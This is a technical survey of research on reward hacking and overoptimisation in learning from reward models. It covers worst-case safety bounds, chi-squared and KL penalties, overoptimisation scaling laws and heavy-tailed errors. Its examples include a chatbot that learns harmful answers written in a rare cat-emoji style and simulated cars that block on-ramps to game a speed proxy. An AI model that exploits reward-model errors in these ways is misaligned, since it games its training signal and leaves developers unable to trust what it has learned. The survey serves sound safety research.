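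They prove that if D gives every possible action some probability, it is safe for any L > 0 once ε is small enough. The proof is short for a single prompt with true rewards between 0 and 1.

1. Let a be the truly best answer and b the one that R̂ scores highest. Since R̂(b) ≥ R̂(a), the regret R(a) − R(b) is at most the error at a plus the error at b, ignoring signs.
2. If every answer has probability at least q under D, an average error of ε allows these two errors to add up to at most ε/q.
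3. The regret is therefore at most ε/q, which is below L whenever ε < qL.

The general condition also covers tasks with many steps. It has the same form with extra factors, and Fluri and colleagues show that it is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. With 1,000 equally likely answers and L = 0.1, ε must be below about 0.0001. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, and the guarantee then requires an accuracy that no amount of training would reach.

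The negative result is that, for a fixed ε, some data distributions allow a reward model to have an average error below ε and still make a high-regret policy optimal. Take a policy with a regret of at least L, and suppose that the data distribution D gives a total probability below ε to the actions this policy takes. Let the learned reward R̂ assign those actions the highest true reward found anywhere, and equal the true reward everywhere else. The error on those actions is at most the full range of the true reward, and they make up less than a share ε of the data, so the average error, as a fraction of that range, is below ε. But under R̂ the bad policy gets the highest possible reward at every step, so it is optimal for R̂.

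In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data contain many harmful answers with low rewards, but probably very few in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model could score harmful answers in that style highly with almost no increase in training error, and the chatbot could then learn to give them.

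Collecting data on cat emojis would still leave another harmful style with too little data. If there are more than 100 harmful styles with no answers in common, at least one of them must have less than 1% of the data, so every data distribution is unsafe when ε = 0.01.

These are worst-case results, so one bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and he calls the results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use, which seems about right. For optimisation without a penalty, the paper also gives a set of linear inequalities on D that test safety exactly, but calculating them requires the true reward.

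### What regularisation changes

Fluri and colleagues prove a similar pair of results for training with a penalty for leaving the reference policy. If the data cover everything, a small enough error guarantees that the trained policy beats the reference policy, provided the reference isn't already the best choice under the true reward minus the penalty. But a data distribution is unsafe if it gives the actions of some worst-possible policy a total probability of at most ε/(1 + C), where C is a finite constant that depends on the task and the penalty. The reward model must overrate those actions by enough to outweigh the penalty, so they must be rarer in the data than they would be without the penalty for the average error to stay below ε.

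With the KL penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(a)·e^(R̂(a)/λ). Suppose ordinary answers have a true reward of 1, and one harmful answer has a true reward of 0 and a reference probability of one in a million. With λ = 0.1, the policy gives the harmful answer half the time if R̂ scores it 0.1 × ln(10⁶) ≈ 1.38 above the ordinary ones. R̂'s error on that answer is then 2.38, but its average error under the reference policy is 0.0000024.

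A rarer harmful answer would be even easier to miss. As an answer's probability falls, the score it needs to overcome the penalty grows only logarithmically, while its weight in the average error shrinks proportionally. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this for reward models trained on preferences. The data are unsafe if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives a low enough probability to some bad answer. A language model gives tiny probabilities to almost all possible answers, so this condition probably holds in practice.

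Limiting the range of the reward model helps. If R̂ must stay between 0 and 1, the policy that maximises the penalised reward with λ = 0.1 can't make any answer more than e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as likely as the reference does. The harmful answer then appears at most 2.2% of the time. At λ = 0.05 the limit rises to about 485 million times, which is too high to give any protection here.

### The correlated-proxies bound

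Laidlaw and colleagues derive a valid lower bound on the true reward from an assumption about the reward model's squared error under the reference policy. Their *occupancy measure* μ is the share of time a policy spends on each combination of situation and action. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, it is the distribution of prompt-answer pairs. Let P and Z be the proxy reward and the true reward, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and assume that their correlation under that policy is r > 0.

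The distance from the reference policy is the χ² divergence, the sum of (μ_π − μ_ref)²/μ_ref over all combinations. The new policy must not do anything the reference policy never does, because that would make χ² infinite.

1. Let e = P − rZ. Under the reference policy, e has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².
2. Since that mean is 0, the average of e under the new policy equals the sum of e·(μ_π − μ_ref).
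3. Write each term as (e·√μ_ref) × ((μ_π − μ_ref)/√μ_ref). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ².
4. The average of e under the new policy is also the proxy gain minus r times the true gain. Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation, the guaranteed true gain is (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. With a proxy gain of 0.6 standard deviations, the guaranteed true gain is zero.

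The factor 1/r might suggest that a worse proxy gives a better guarantee. It doesn't, because the bound can never exceed √χ² × (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, which is 0.5√χ² at r = 0.8 and only 0.27√χ² at r = 0.5. (The paper says in words that the bound decreases with r, but its formula for this limit increases.)

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend maximising the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ², instead of a multiple of the KL divergence. Raising the probability of the harmful answer in the example from one in a million to one half gives a KL divergence of only 6.2 but a χ² of about 250,000. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, whereas χ² averages the ratio itself.

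### Improvement without optimality

At the reference policy, the gains and χ² are zero, so the bound is tight there. As with majorise–minimise algorithms, any policy that raises the bound above its starting value must improve the true reward. The bound doesn't limit how far that policy falls short of the best one, unless the reference policy is already nearly optimal.

The guarantee is also weaker than in the smooth majorise–minimise case, where the bound has the same slope as the objective at the current point. Here, for small policy changes, the penalty √χ² grows linearly with the size of the change, not quadratically. The bound can therefore fall in every direction from the reference policy, even when some change would improve both the learned and the true reward.

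One of Laidlaw and colleagues' constructions, with r = 0.5, shows this. Suppose two thirds of prompts are questions, and the reference policy answers half of them well. The other third of prompts are greetings, which allow only one reply.

| Case | Share under the reference | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad answer | 1/3 | −1 | 0 |
| Greeting | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

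Answering every question well would raise the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations and the proxy by 0.41. But χ² is then 2/3, so the bound is (0.41 − 0.71)/0.5 = −0.60. A smaller improvement shrinks both terms by the same factor, so the bound stays negative and maximising it leaves the policy unchanged. The greetings make the proxy much less correlated with the true reward, although no policy can affect them.

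Such cases exist for every r between 0 and 1, and so do cases where maximising the bound gives the truly best policy. Whether the bound is useful for a particular task therefore has to be tested empirically.

### Experiments with the χ² penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tested five tasks with flawed proxy rewards. In a traffic simulator, for example, the true reward depended on commuting time and the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which let motorway traffic move freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. In the chatbot task, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one provided the "true" reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

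| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

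In every task, optimising the proxy without a penalty did worse than not training at all, while optimising it with a χ² penalty on occupancy improved on the reference policy. In pandemic control, the penalised method achieved only about a ninth of the possible improvement, which is consistent with a bound that guarantees only that the policy improves on the reference.

Much of the advantage over the usual penalty comes from penalising differences in occupancy instead of action probabilities. In the glucose task, a KL penalty on occupancy gave a result of −48.9, close to the −47.6 with χ². A policy in this task can give slightly less insulin at each step, so that its actions stay close to the reference policy's while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on action probabilities barely increases when this happens, but a penalty on occupancy does. Laidlaw and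 colleagues prove that, in a very broad family of penalties based on action probabilities alone, none can guarantee an improvement in tasks with many steps.

For a single-answer chatbot, the two kinds of penalty are the same, so the only choice left is between KL and χ². The χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, with standard deviations across runs of 0.07 and 0.27 respectively, which is weak evidence for χ². The researchers also used the true reward to choose the strength of every penalty, which a developer couldn't do.

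### The worst true reward for a given correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same assumption but calculate the exact worst case. Their policy maximises its reward under the least favourable true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. With the same scaling as before, and p for the proxy gain, this worst case is

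true gain = r·p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²).

This is because the true reward can be written as r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a part that is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy. The proxy part contributes r·p to the change in expected true reward. Movement along the proxy accounts for p² of the policy's total change, χ², which leaves χ² − p² for movement in other directions. In the worst case, the uncorrelated part of the true reward points directly opposite to this remaining movement.

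The table compares the two guarantees at r = 0.8 and χ² = 1.

| Proxy gain | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.25 | −0.23 |

A proxy gain of 1 is the largest possible at χ² = 1, so the policy has moved only along the proxy, and its true gain is exactly 0.8. But both formulas are zero when p² = (1 − r²)χ² and positive when p² is larger. The newer formula therefore certifies larger improvements for the same policies. It can still lead to a different policy, because it ranks the certified ones differently.

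In four tasks (traffic, pandemic, glucose and chatbot), Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than the earlier method and competitive true rewards. The worst-case comparison is a bit one-sided because it uses the quantity their own method maximises, at the value of r used in training. They also found, more informatively, that the earlier method's policies still visited situations that the reference policy never did. A second network, which estimates how far the policy has moved, had received too little training. Training it more thoroughly improved the earlier method as well. In practice, the guarantee therefore depends on another learned quantity, whose errors matter most where data are scarce.

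Another difficulty is that calculating the correlation r requires the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They also developed a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It had the best worst-case return over such sums, but performed worse when the true reward contained features missing from training.

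### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the best-known measurements of what happens far from the reference policy. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and optimised against the proxies. This let them plot the gold reward against the KL divergence K from the starting policy.

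The gold reward rises roughly in proportion to √K and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. For *best-of-N* sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, the fitted curve is d(α − βd), where d = √K. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines for methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train on the preferences without a separate reward model. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports the same pattern in a wide range of simpler environments and derives a rule for stopping early enough to avoid the decline.

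The 2022 study varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to any given prompt. After M comparisons, no policy within a KL divergence of K can gain more than

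σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The two terms have separate explanations:

- The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards. Moving the average of a normal distribution up by g standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least g²/2, so the gain is at most σ√(2K).
- M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant. The policy knows nothing about the rest, and the best of n normal values lies at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean on average.

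They also construct comparisons and a proxy that reach this limit up to a constant factor. With pM = 1,000, the second term is 7.6, so a KL budget above that can't raise the limit. Multiplying the data by 1,000 raises the limit on the gain by only 38%. They advise increasing the KL budget in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached, with N up to 8,192. The table gives the R² of four formulas fitted to the smallest proxy's results, where 1 is a perfect fit.

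| Growth with M | R², noiseless labels | R², noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| ln M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

This is strong evidence that returns diminish very quickly, but it hardly distinguishes √(ln M) from ln M, although √(ln M) fit significantly better for the larger proxies. The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest data set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the growth may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

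The theory explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. Its ideal proxy assigns each answer the expected true reward given the comparisons, so any policy's average proxy reward equals its average true reward, and a larger KL budget never lowers the average true reward. The gold reward can fall only if the proxy overrates the answers that optimisation selects.

### Light and heavy tails

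Let the proxy reward be U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. If V and X are independent standard normal variables, answers with a proxy reward of u have an average true value of u/2. The other half of the proxy reward is error, on average, but selecting for a higher proxy reward always raises the average true value.

Suppose instead that the proxy is exact except for one answer in 100,000, which contains a glitch that makes the reward model score it 10 regardless of quality. The table shows the average true value of answers that score above a threshold.

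| Threshold | KL divergence with glitches | True value, no glitches | True value with glitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 3.28 | 3.26 |
| 4 | 10.1 | 4.23 | 3.21 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 5.19 | 0.14 |

Up to a threshold of 3, the glitches make almost no difference. At 5, so few genuine answers pass that 97% of the selected answers are glitches, and the average value is almost back to zero, where it started. The proxy and the true reward are still strongly correlated over all answers, so a test on ordinary data wouldn't detect the collapse.

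A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise. The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains how this difference affects the sum of value and error. With normal tails, each extra unit of value or error is harder to find than the last, so a very high total most likely combines high value with high error. Extra units become relatively easier to find when the tails are heavy, and a very high total then most likely comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error.

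In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two results about selecting answers whose learned reward exceeds a threshold, assuming that true value and error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the standard one) and the value's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average true value of the selected answers returns to its level before selection as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential, as a normal tail is, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

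### When a KL penalty does not help

A KL penalty may not keep the policy away from extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, policies can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while their KL divergence is arbitrarily close to zero.

If the probability that the error exceeds t is 1/t³, errors above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that produces them one time in 100,000, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises the average proxy reward by at least 10 with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require a KL divergence of at least 50. The policy in the heavy-tailed case is no better than the reference, because it behaves the same way 99.999% of the time.

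The same policy has a χ² divergence of about 100 million, so a χ² penalty would rule it out. The Cauchy–Schwarz step in the correlated-proxies bound shows that no policy can raise an average by more than √χ² standard deviations. This limit also holds for heavy-tailed distributions, as long as the variance is finite.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, generalise this with the Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL as a limiting case and ln(1 + χ²) as the case of order 2. For errors whose tails fall like e^(−t^θ), a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps reward inflation finite even when the tails are heavy (θ < 1). They also show that the reward from best-of-n sampling grows at most like (ln n)^(1/θ). Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises this bound by 41% when θ = 2, as with Gaussian errors,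 and quadruples it when θ = ½. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, and with attacks that search for high-scoring token sequences, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did.

The KL result proves that bad policies with high scores exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them. A bounded or light-tailed reward function would also prevent this failure. They examined the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately normal. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is decent evidence of light tails in these two models, but the search could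 have missed an extreme error.

If the errors are light-tailed, the most likely explanation for the decline in the overoptimisation curves is that error and value aren't independent. When they are independent, selecting for a high proxy reward can never give worse-than-average answers. But in Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot task, optimisation without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16.

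When rating errors depend on a plan's true value, choosing the highest-rated plan can be worse than choosing at random, even if the ratings are right on average. Suppose half of all plans are simple, with a value of 0 that everyone rates correctly. The other half are elaborate, with a value of −1, and raters are equally likely to overrate or underrate them by 3. The highest rating, 2, always belongs to an elaborate plan. Choosing it gives a value of −1, while choosing at random gives −0.5 on average. Lighter tails would not help, because the errors already never exceed 3 in either direction.
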